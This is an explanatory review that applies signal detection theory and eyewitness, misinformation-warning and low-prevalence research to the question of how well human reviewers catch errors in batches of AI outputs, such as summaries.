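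In the experiments by Menne and colleagues, false accusations rose much less with lineup size than they would have if witnesses had judged each face independently with a fixed threshold. In sequential lineups, the rate rose from 58.5% with three people to 63.7% with six, while independent judgments would have produced 83%. In simultaneous lineups, it rose from 42.5% to 44.0%, compared with a predicted 67%. The gap was just as wide in the second experiment.

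Witnesses may have become stricter when they had more faces to consider. Or people may differ, with some inclined to pick somebody and others inclined to reject any lineup. Extra faces would then add few false accusations, because the people inclined to pick somebody would have done so anyway.

Differences between reviewers could have a large effect on the risk of false accusations in a batch of AI outputs. Suppose half of all managers never accuse a sound summary and the other half accuse 20% of them. The average f is still 10%. In a batch of 20 with one flaw, a randomly chosen manager has a 49% chance of accusing at least one sound summary, compared with 86% if every manager had an f of 10%. For the suspicious half, the chance is 99%. An employer who knows only the average would overestimate the risk for managers in general and underestimate it for the suspicious half.

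Judgments could also depend on what else is in the batch. *Judged in Company* (2026) measures this for AI models that rate several items at once. Across five models and three tasks, regrouping the items into new batches changed the ratings 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as rewording the instructions did. Human reviewers may not behave the same way, but the result is a reason to test whether they judge each item independently before assuming that they do.

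### Detection and guessing in the lineup experiments

A witness can pick the culprit by recognising him or by a lucky guess, and a lucky guess is more likely in a smaller lineup. Menne and colleagues separated the two with a statistical model that has four probabilities:

- dP, the chance that the witness detects the culprit when he is there
- dA, the chance that the witness detects that he is absent
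- b, the chance that a witness who has detected nothing picks the suspect because he stands out from the fillers
- g, the chance that a witness who has neither detected anything nor been drawn to the suspect guesses and picks someone

A guess falls on each of the n people equally often. The chance of picking the culprit is therefore

dP + (1 − dP)[b + (1 − b)g/n]

and the chance of picking an innocent suspect when the culprit is absent is

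(1 − dA)[b + (1 − b)g/n]

The researchers assumed lineup size affects only how often witnesses detect the culprit (dP) and how often they guess (g). They estimated b at 0.07 in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second. They estimated dA at 0.11 in both, so witnesses rarely knew that the culprit was absent. In both experiments, witnesses detected the culprit more often and guessed less often in the smaller lineups. The difference in detection remained when they looked only at the first of the four lineups each person saw.

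In *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions*, Therre, Bell and colleagues (2024) again compared lineups of three and six people, using the same videos. They also told about half of the participants that the culprit was "unlikely" to be in the lineup and that they should choose someone only if very certain. This warning was misleading, since half of the lineups contained a culprit. The other participants heard only that he might be absent. The experiment with sequential lineups had 1,006 participants and the one with simultaneous lineups had 1,027.

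| Lineup and instruction | People in it | dP | g | Picked the culprit, when present | Picked someone innocent, when the culprit was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, "unlikely" | 3 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 42% | 39% |
| Sequential, neutral | 3 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 51% | 58% |
| Sequential, "unlikely" | 6 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 25% | 50% |
| Sequential, neutral | 6 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 31% | 66% |
| Simultaneous, "unlikely" | 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 43% | 33% |
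| Simultaneous, neutral | 3 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 49% | 45% |
| Simultaneous, "unlikely" | 6 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 29% | 30% |
| Simultaneous, neutral | 6 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 36% | 47% |

Detection was again better in the smaller lineups. Guessing was rarer only in the sequential ones, so the earlier finding about guessing is less certain.

By these estimates, an innocent suspect is also at greater risk in a small lineup. If nobody stands out and the witness detects nothing, the suspect's chance of being picked is the probability of guessing, g, divided by the number of people in the lineup, n. In the sequential lineups with neutral instructions, that is 0.59/3, or 20%, with three people and 0.68/6, or 11%, with six. Witnesses guessed less often in the smaller lineup, but each guess was twice as likely to fall on the suspect.

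Therre and colleagues tested whether discouraging guesses could remove this disadvantage. They compared three-person lineups with the "unlikely" instruction to six-person lineups with the neutral one. Witnesses picked the culprit more often from the smaller lineups, at 42% versus 31% in sequential lineups and 43% versus 36% in simultaneous ones.

Witnesses picked the innocent suspect about equally often in sequential lineups of three people (14.5%) and six (14.8%). In simultaneous lineups, the rates were 15.4% with three people and 12.1% with six. The difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers conclude that the rates are equal, but the experiment can't rule out a modest extra risk.

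The rate at which witnesses accused anyone innocent is more relevant to someone checking AI outputs. That rate was clearly lower for the smaller lineups with the discouraging instruction, at 39% against 66% in sequential lineups and 33% against 47% in simultaneous ones.

### Do people really detect less in a larger set?

Menne and colleagues suggest that the extra faces use up mental resources or interfere with the witness's memory of the culprit. They acknowledge that this is speculation. Results from earlier studies are mixed on whether witnesses are better at telling culprits from innocent suspects in small lineups.

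Part of the drop in dP could come from the detection-and-guessing model itself, in which detection either happens or doesn't. In signal detection theory, the culprit has to look more familiar than every filler, which is harder with more fillers even if the witness's memory is just as good. Under this theory, a witness with a d′ of 0.8 who must pick someone would be right 57% of the time with three people in the lineup and 38% with six. Fitting the detection-and-guessing model to those results would give a dP of 0.36 with three people and 0.26 with six, even though the witness's sensitivity had not changed. Therre and colleagues found a fall from 0.37 to 0.28 with neutral instructions and simultaneous lineups.

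The fall was steeper in the sequential lineups, from 0.37 to 0.19, and the scoring may have contributed. Participants could pick several faces, but the researchers counted only the last pick. So if someone correctly picked the culprit and then wrongly picked a later face, the researchers recorded a miss, and a longer lineup gives more opportunities for that mistake.

Simulations support the idea that lineup size alone needn't reduce sensitivity. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* (Wetmore, McAdoo and colleagues, 2017) simulated witnesses who compare each face with an imperfect memory and pick the best match if it is good enough. When the innocent suspect resembled the culprit no more than the fillers did, witnesses separated guilty from innocent suspects equally well in lineups of 3, 6 and 12 people. But every simulated witness had the same quality of memory regardless of lineup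 size, so the result can't show whether extra faces disturb a real memory.

The evidence that larger lineups make guilty suspects harder to identify is stronger than the evidence for why. *A meta-analysis of lineup size effects on eyewitness identification* (Juncu and Fitzgerald, 2021) combined 14 experiments with 17,088 participants and found that larger lineups protected innocent suspects better but made guilty ones harder to identify. *Lineup Size and Number of Cues*, a thesis that tested lineups of up to 24 people, also found that correct identifications fell as lineups grew.

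### From lineups to AI outputs

Juncu and Fitzgerald calculated which lineup size does the least harm if accusing an innocent suspect is ten times as bad as missing a guilty one. Under most assumptions about how often suspects are guilty, larger lineups did less harm. This conclusion should not be applied to AI outputs, because it depends on the fillers. The police know that a witness who picks a filler is mistaken, so nobody is charged. But when the manager accuses a sound summary, nobody knows that it is sound, and someone has to check it again or rewrite it. Every summary is in the suspect's position, so the employer should care about the total number of false accusations as well as the risk to each summary.

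Witnesses also have to compare faces with a memory that may already be fading, and looking harder at the photographs can't restore it. The manager can check the numbers against the original report. If extra faces harm detection by interfering with memory, a reviewer who has the source at hand may largely avoid that harm. But checking 50 summaries could take days, while looking at six faces takes seconds, so the manager has time limits that the witnesses did not.

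Competition among the items is more likely to carry over. A reviewer who has to name one output will pick the flawed one only if it looks worse than all the others, whatever kind of evidence the reviewer uses. How steeply performance falls as the batch grows depends on d′, the reviewer's ability to tell flawed outputs from sound ones, which an employer would have to measure for the actual task.

No published experiment appears to have varied the size of a batch of AI outputs and measured how reviewers' hits and false accusations changed.

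*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) varied the number of documents and planted errors in them, but the reviewer was an AI model. It detected errors reasonably well with 1 to 10 documents, but detection fell sharply at 48. But the model had to fetch every document from a web address, so it may have failed to retrieve some. In one trial with a single document, it reported six problems that the researchers hadn't planted. They couldn't tell whether these were false accusations or real mistakes in the original paper. An experiment with human reviewers would need outputs already confirmed to be sound.

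Studies of human online workers have varied batch size with material other than AI outputs. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (2011), larger batches had no noticeable effect on accuracy when workers rated squares by size. But when workers had to compare squares with one another, larger groups deterred them. They finished the work in about 0.3 hours with groups of five and took more than an hour with groups of ten, and the researchers gave up on groups of 20 after several hours. In *Crowdsourcing of Real-world Image Annotation via Visual Properties* (2026), most annotators preferred tasks of 50 images to tasks of 10, 30 or 100. They preferred 50 partly because short tasks earned them little, and their preference doesn't show that they worked most accurately at that size.

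In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants tried to tell AI-generated images from real photographs and could stop whenever they chose. Three-quarters saw 16 images or fewer, and one person judged 502. People who continued may have been more skilled or more interested than those who left, so comparing the two groups' accuracy wouldn't isolate the effect of the number of images.

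## Does a warning improve detection or only raise suspicion?

A warning can raise the hit rate by making people look harder, which increases their sensitivity, or merely by making them accuse more readily, which lowers their threshold. The false accusation rate is needed to tell these two effects apart.

Suppose the manager catches 50% of wrong summaries and flags 25% of correct ones as wrong, and a warning raises the hit rate to 75%.

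| | Hit rate (h) | False accusation rate (f) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | +0.34 |
| After, if only suspicion rose | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| After, if both changed | 75% | 35% | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| After, if only detection improved | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0.00 |

(In the last row, c falls only because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and the curve for wrong summaries has moved. The manager's standard for accusing is the same as before.)

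### General warnings about fakes and false news

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,396 Americans a video of an actor posing as a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw a genuine recording and half saw a deepfake version. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

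Viewers then rated how much they agreed that the video was a deepfake, from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the genuine recording. If the warning had improved detection, the rating would have risen more for the deepfake. It rose more for the genuine recording, though the difference may be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose. Of the viewers who were warned, 34.6% thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who were not. Warned viewers were also 14.1 percentage points less likely to accept that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

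Careful viewers had little to find in either experiment. Unwarned people couldn't tell the deepfake of the actor from the original, and the Romney clip had no fake version. The results show that a warning can raise suspicion when looking harder doesn't help, but they don't show that a warning never improves detection.

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. The researchers showed some of their 897 Canadian participants a two-minute video on how people can use AI tools to make political disinformation, then asked everyone to judge eight news items, half of them fake. Sensitivity was close to zero both with the video (d′ = 0.14) and without it (d′ = 0.12). Participants who saw the video called more items fake, but the evidence for this is weak. The test treated each person's eight verdicts as independent, and when the researchers calculated response bias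 (c) for each person, the shift from −0.07 to −0.22 was not statistically significant.

People are better at judging headlines. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) reports a May 2017 experiment with 2,994 Americans recruited online, most of whom rated the accuracy of six false and three true political headlines on a scale from 1 to 4. Some first read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. Without a warning, people rated the true headlines about a point higher than the false ones. The warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and of true ones by 0.12. Both effects are small and the difference between them could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped people tell true headlines from false ones.

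Clayton and colleagues suggest that people may overcorrect. They compare the result to the "tainted truth" effect in eyewitness research, where people warned about misinformation recognise fewer true details.

### Warnings about errors in AI answers

A general warning did better in the experiment closest to ordinary chatbot use. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) gave 419 Americans 18 questions with answers written by ChatGPT. Six answers were accurate, six contained a subtle fabrication and six a glaring one. For example, the correct answer "white" became "pale violet" in the subtle version and neon green in the glaring one. About half the participants saw a tag on every answer reading "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

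The tag lowered accuracy ratings for both kinds of fabricated answer and had no significant effect on ratings of the accurate ones. The effect was small, and ratings on a five-point scale don't convert directly into d′. But the tag's effect differed significantly between fabricated and accurate answers, as expected if it improved detection. It probably helped because many of these errors, unlike the deepfake of the actor, were visible to anyone who stopped to think.

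Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in a task that people could do almost perfectly alone. Participants played clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. An AI's suggested diagnosis appeared above each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong for ten of them, always the ones with the same 60–40 split of colours. The researchers kept these out of the first ten samples because people who see an AI fail early may distrust it afterwards.

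In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warned groups read that AI systems "are not infallible", can be biased, and can make wrong recommendations.

The diagnosis had only two options, so every error meant either following wrong advice from the AI or rejecting correct advice. The table compares the ten samples with wrong advice to the ten that had correct advice and the reverse colour split, which should have been about as hard to diagnose. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages.

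| Experiment | Information about the AI | Followed wrong advice | Rejected correct advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 29% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 2.6 |
| 2 | no warning | 30% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 2 | general warning | 17% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 3 | no warning | 35% | 3% | 2.3 |
| 3 | general warning | 32% | 5% | 2.1 |

In the first two experiments, warned people followed much less wrong advice and rejected hardly any more correct advice. The third experiment used the same general warning as the second, but the warning gave no significant protection while the AI was on. In the second and third experiments combined, people followed wrong advice about 24% of the time with the warning and 32% without it, so the best guess is that the general warning helps modestly.

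The abstract also goes further than the data on two points. It attributes the first result to emphasising errors rather than accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other. In the third experiment, after the AI was switched off, warned people made fewer of its characteristic errors than unwarned people (15% against 24%), but that difference wasn't significant either. Vicente and Matute read this as protection against absorbing the AI's bias because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

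In the third experiment, a control group that worked without the AI got only 4% of the critical samples wrong. Participants who saw the AI's labels had the same ability but didn't use it when a label was wrong. A warning that gets people to examine the tissue again can therefore raise d′ without teaching them anything, but only if they can already recognise the error.

### Why warnings about a particular item did less damage

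Some participants in the headline experiment saw tags on four of the six false headlines. A "Disputed" tag lowered a headline's rating by 0.24 points and a "Rated false" tag lowered it by 0.34, three to four times the effect of the general warning. The share of people who thought a false headline was at least somewhat accurate fell from 29% to 19% with the "Disputed" tag and to 16% with the "Rated false" tag. The tags had no measurable effect on belief in true headlines.

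A general warning gives readers no information about which headlines are false, so they can only apply a stricter standard to all of them. A tag gives them evidence about one headline without changing their standard. But Clayton and colleagues tagged only false headlines, so anyone who believed the tags was bound to improve, and that improvement would reflect the fact-checkers' skill rather than the reader's. An employer who could label AI summaries that accurately would have little need for the manager to review them.

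Tags can also make untagged items look more trustworthy, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Clayton and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind on untagged false headlines, but their estimates of 0.02 and 0.04 points are close to the 0.03 that Pennycook and Rand reported earlier, and Clayton and colleagues' study was too small to detect an effect of that size. Among people who saw "Rated false" tags, the general warning no longer lowered belief in true headlines, perhaps because the tags showed them which headlines were false.

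Knowing that an item is false doesn't always stop people from using it. In three experiments reported in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral wrong. Most relied on the confession when judging guilt despite a warning that this specific video was fake, even if they believed the warning. The researchers can't rule out that their framing of the task contributed. Similarly, a manager could correctly mark a summary as wrong and still have its sales figure in mind at the next meeting.

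### Disclaimers and uncertainty marks in chatbot answers

Researchers who study chatbots call a miss "over-reliance," which means accepting a wrong answer, and a false accusation "under-reliance," which means rejecting a correct one.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both detection and suspicion. They had 400 people answer hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimate the number of beans in a jar. People answered alone first, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or reworked so that it gave no direct answer.

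All three changes reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the AI's advice overall, even when it was right. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing between the AI's answer and their own, and only on the LSAT task, which had two questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI than after they made the right one, so a reviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to whether a reported error is real.

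Highlighting had the weakest effect on reliance of the three, and it had the opposite effect in a later experiment. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often overall, without making them better at detecting errors. Readers may have taken the unmarked words as confirmed, much as they do with untagged headlines. Marking the relationships stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, seemingly because they used the marks in place of checking.

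Other results are more favourable. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a lab study in which highlighting by confidence helped users catch errors. The difference may come partly from how well the marks match the errors. A model can assign low confidence to a choice between two synonyms and high confidence to a wrong date, in which case the marks would flag the synonym and miss the date.

### Four ways to word the warning

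Signal detection theory gives a benchmark for how a reviewer should respond to a warning. If p is the chance that an output is flawed, the reviewer should accuse it when the evidence is more likely under "flawed" than under "sound" by a factor of at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false accusation / cost of a miss)

A warning that raises the reviewer's estimate of p should therefore lower the threshold, and one that reduces the estimate should raise it.

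| Wording | Expected effect on the threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Outputs may contain mistakes" | Lowers it for every output, if the reviewer had expected fewer mistakes | Mixed: better discrimination in Nahar and colleagues, general doubt in Clayton and colleagues, one success and one near-null result in Vicente and Matute |
| "At least one is wrong" | Lowers it sharply in a small batch and hardly at all in a large one | Lewis and colleagues only, with no unwarned group that answered the same question |
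| "About one in ten is wrong" | Moves it up or down, depending on what the reviewer had assumed | Less reliance on wrong advice in the first experiment by Vicente and Matute |
| "This one is doubtful" | Lowers it for one output and may raise it for the rest | Strong for accurate tags on headlines, mixed for uncertainty marks in AI answers |

The warning "Outputs may contain mistakes" gives no error rate, so its effect depends on what the reviewer already believes. Someone who uses chatbots daily has probably seen that sentence hundreds of times and may learn nothing from it.

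The effect of the warning "at least one is wrong" depends on the size of the batch. Suppose the manager thinks each summary independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. A batch of ten then has a 40% chance of containing an error. Once the manager knows it contains one, the chance for each summary rises to 5/40, or about 12.5%. A batch of 50 already has a 92% chance of containing an error, so the same warning raises the chance for each summary only to 5.4%. The manager's threshold for judging a summary wrong should also fall as they work through a small batch and find nothing. If nine summaries out of ten are certainly correct, the tenth must be wrong, however good it looks.

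Telling reviewers the error rate can lead them to flag more outputs or fewer, depending on the rate they had assumed. Suppose a manager has a d′ of 1.8 and considers both kinds of error equally bad. If the manager assumes that one summary in 100 is wrong, the best threshold for flagging catches only 5% of wrong summaries. On learning that the rate is one in ten, the manager should lower the threshold, which would catch 37% of wrong summaries and flag about 2% of correct ones. A manager who had assumed that half were wrong would have been catching 82%, and should flag fewer summaries on learning the same rate.

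Real reviewers are unlikely to be that orderly. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the AI was wrong 16.7% of the time, but people who had read that it was 80% correct later estimated that it had been wrong 35% of the time. The group given no figure made the most accurate estimate, 22.3%, but followed the most wrong advice. Vicente and Matute also cite Kim and Song, who found that people accepted less of an AI's advice after reading either "80% accuracy" or "20% error rate" than with no figure, and that the two wordings had the same effect. A reviewer might also treat "one in ten" as a quota and flag one summary in every batch of ten. If errors fall at random, 35% of those batches contain no errors, so the flagged summary would be correct.

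The value of marking individual outputs as doubtful depends on how accurate the marks are. Suppose ten of 100 summaries are wrong, and an automatic checker marks six of those and nine of the 90 correct ones. A marked summary is then wrong 40% of the time and an unmarked one about 5% of the time. The manager should be quicker to judge the 15 marked summaries wrong, but four of the ten errors are among the 85 unmarked ones, which now look safer.

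### The case for warning reviewers and the case against

The main argument for warnings is that people who don't expect errors rarely look for them. Tulin and colleagues cite research in which people, without a prompt, questioned the truth of what they heard less than 10% of the time. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study of medical questions in which people with access to an AI checked facts less and did worse. Noticing that an AI makes mistakes also doesn't always stop people from following its wrong advice. In the second experiment by Vicente and Matute, 82% of the unwarned group said afterwards that they had spotted errors in the AI's advice, yet this group followed about 30% of the wrong recommendations.

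This argument is weaker for someone whose job is to review. Asking a person to judge whether a statement is accurate may be enough to make them suspicious, and a manager checking ten summaries already knows that some could be wrong. Most of the experiments above asked even the unwarned groups to judge accuracy, so they may underestimate how much a warning helps casual readers but better reflect how much it helps assigned reviewers.

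A warning may make reviewers more suspicious without making them better at detecting errors, as happened with the deepfake of the actor. The harm is greatest when the warning is false. Vicente and Matute cite Gaba and colleagues, who found that people trusted a fair AI model less when it came with an explicit warning about bias. An employer who puts the same stern warning on every batch, flawed or not, risks making reviewers distrust the sound ones.

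Whether a warning improves detection on a given task depends largely on whether the reviewer could recognise the flaw on a second look. If they could, even a vague reminder can help, but otherwise they need better evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that sources help more than explanations. In its experiment with 308 people, adding an explanation to an AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones.

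## What happens when flawed outputs are rare or the batch is long?

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It suggests that a reviewer who catches most flaws in a test where half the outputs are flawed could catch a far smaller share in daily work, where perhaps one in a hundred is. But in some experiments, people flagged things more readily as real cases became rare. The result seems to depend largely on what people know about the error rate.

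### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered pictures for tools. When the share of pictures containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Other researchers have since found the effect with luggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

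Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) measured false alarms as well as misses in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*. They showed 16 drivers hundreds of dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and asked whether each contained a hazard. After every clip, the drivers saw a message showing whether they were right.

| Clips with a hazard | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
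| 50% | 18.2% | 8.6% | 2.31 | +0.24 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 1.4% | 2.53 | +0.99 |

The drivers missed more than twice the share of hazards when hazards were rare, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, but their threshold for reporting a hazard became much stricter. Pressing "no hazard" out of habit does not fully explain the misses, because another group that could correct its answers still missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones. In another experiment, drivers missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of clips contained one and 56.9% when 1% did. The 56.9% figure is rough because each driver saw only five hazards at that rate.

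Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. On average, low prevalence made people's thresholds stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished.

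Rarity also seems to matter for each kind of target separately. In the mobile game Airport Scanner, players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap could arise because some items are easier to see than others. Still, a manager who often finds wrong sales figures in AI summaries might overlook an invented quotation because it is the first one in months.

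### Stricter thresholds and shorter searches

Researchers usually explain the effect by saying that people want more evidence before calling something a target and give up sooner when they haven't found one.

Wanting more evidence is partly sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, drivers with the sensitivity in the table would make the fewest errors at 4% prevalence by missing about half of all hazards. They missed 40%, so by that standard they needed too little evidence before reporting a hazard. But if missing a hazard is 24 times as bad as braking for nothing, they should miss only about 10%. The low-prevalence effect is therefore mainly a problem where misses are much worse than false alarms, as they often are when the reviewer is the last person to see an output.

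Giving up sooner can be sensible too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI draft that has a probability q of containing an error. If there is an error, the time needed to find it varies randomly around an average of κ minutes, and the chance of still not having found it falls exponentially. Checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of

q₀ = κ / (cost of an error that escapes − cost of repairing one that is found)

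with both costs in minutes. Above that rate, the best time to spend is κ ln(q/q₀). It follows that the worker catches a share 1 − q₀/q of the errors. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and letting it escape costs 600, so q₀ is about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% |
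| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% |

In every row, about 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error. A more accurate AI saves this worker time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through, until the AI is so accurate that checking stops.

Reviewers may miss errors if they believe errors are rarer than they are. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment did not test people, but a manager who has heard that the AI is "99% accurate" has the same reason to skim.

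### Changing what reviewers see and how they answer

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested ways to reduce misses on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for blasts, a kind of cancerous cell, in pictures of white blood cells. Blasts made up 20% of the images the researchers wanted labelled. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, which made up a third of the total and were the only ones on which participants learned whether they had been right.

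The researchers set the share of blasts in the feedback images at either 20% or 50%. They also had some participants answer yes or no and others give a probability that the cell was a blast.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy cells. When blasts made up 50% of the feedback, individuals missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though blasts were still just as rare in the other images. Participants evidently based their expectations on the feedback. An employer who trains reviewers on corrected examples therefore also sets their thresholds for flagging errors, perhaps unintentionally.

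Asking for probabilities did little for individuals, but it helped when the researchers averaged the answers of nine people. It also allowed them to correct the answers afterwards, which they call recalibration. They used the images with known answers to estimate how a person's stated probabilities differed from the truth, then adjusted the rest with the formula

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

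where p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one. The number β shifts all the probabilities up or down, and α pushes them towards the extremes or pulls them towards the middle.

| Answers, with 20% blasts in the feedback | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
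| Nine people, each recalibrated, then averaged | about 55% | under 3% |
| The same, with the average recalibrated as well | about 9% | about 3% |

Recalibrating individuals made the misses worse. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person saw too few known answers for a stable correction. Another, simpler reason may be that when only 20% of cells are blasts, a well-calibrated person who can't tell whether a cell is a blast should answer 20%, and the researchers counted anything below 50% as "no".

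Averages of nine people's probability estimates were also far too low. When the average was between 29% and 43%, about three-quarters of the cells were blasts. Recalibration moved many of these averages above 50%, which is why misses fell so sharply. By the usual formula, d′ was about 1.5 for one person and 3.2 for the recalibrated group. The group was much better at telling the cells apart, so the improvement did not come only from a lower threshold.

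Without such a correction, adding people can increase misses. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students missed 51.1% of blasts at 10% prevalence. Because the typical student was wrong about a blast more often than right, majority votes among seven students missed even more.

### When rarity makes people accuse more

The opposite effect is called prevalence-induced concept change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. By the end, those students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

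The effect also appeared when participants acted as an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they would have approved before. In the dot task, the effect persisted despite a warning that blue dots would become less common and despite an instruction to be consistent. A $10 bonus for the most consistent students reduced the effect but did not remove it.

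A manager's standard for what counts as an error could drift in the same way. As the AI improves and wrong figures disappear from its summaries, the manager may start to mark loose paraphrases as errors and conclude that the AI has not improved.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, produced both effects with the same blue and purple dots. Once blue dots became rare, people who were told after each dot whether they were right called fewer dots blue, while people without feedback called more dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become more reluctant to answer "blue". They suggest that people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "not blue", and compensate by answering "blue" more often.

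A large experiment on AI fakes fits this account, although its headline result was that prevalence hardly matters. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) gave 1,006 people 20 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, of which either four or 16 were fake. Participants weren't told how many were fake and got no feedback. People who saw only four fakes were 5.8 percentage points better at recognising fakes and 7.2 points worse at recognising real speeches than those who saw 16. They were more inclined to call a speech fake when fakes were rare, as concept change predicts. The two differences largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same in both groups.

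### Which effect to expect when reviewing AI outputs

Few reviewers of AI outputs learn after each judgment whether they were right, which would seem to favour concept change. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped giving feedback after each clip, drivers missed 26.6% of rare hazards and 23.6% of common ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The low-prevalence effect disappeared but did not reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe the same result in other search tasks without feedback.

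Reviewers can learn that flaws are rare from being told so, as well as from feedback. The students who missed 51.1% of blasts got no feedback during the main part of the experiment, but the researchers told them the share of blasts before each block of images. An employer who announces a low error rate to reviewers could therefore produce the low-prevalence effect without giving them any feedback.

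The kind of flaw probably matters as well. Levari and colleagues used categories with no objective boundary, such as "blue" and "unethical", which people can stretch to cover more cases. A summary that lists sales of 40 million when the report lists 14 million is wrong whatever the manager has seen that day. Judgments of tone, bias or misleading emphasis seem much more open to drift.

In practice, feedback may also be lopsided. A colleague checks a sound summary that the manager flags and reports that it was fine, but often nobody finds out about a flawed one that the manager misses. Kosovicheva and colleagues raise a similar worry about drivers, who mostly learn that they did not need to brake. In their experiment, telling people only about their misses weakened the low-prevalence effect, with people missing 25.6% of hazards when they were rare and 16.1% when they were common. Telling people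 only about their false alarms could well strengthen the effect.

### What a long batch adds

A long batch can lower the hit rate even if the share of flawed outputs stays the same. In a classic 1948 study, Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report every double jump. Detection fell by 10–15% within the first half hour, as Voss recounts in a blog post. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite later work that attributes such declines to a stricter threshold for reporting rather than lost sensitivity.

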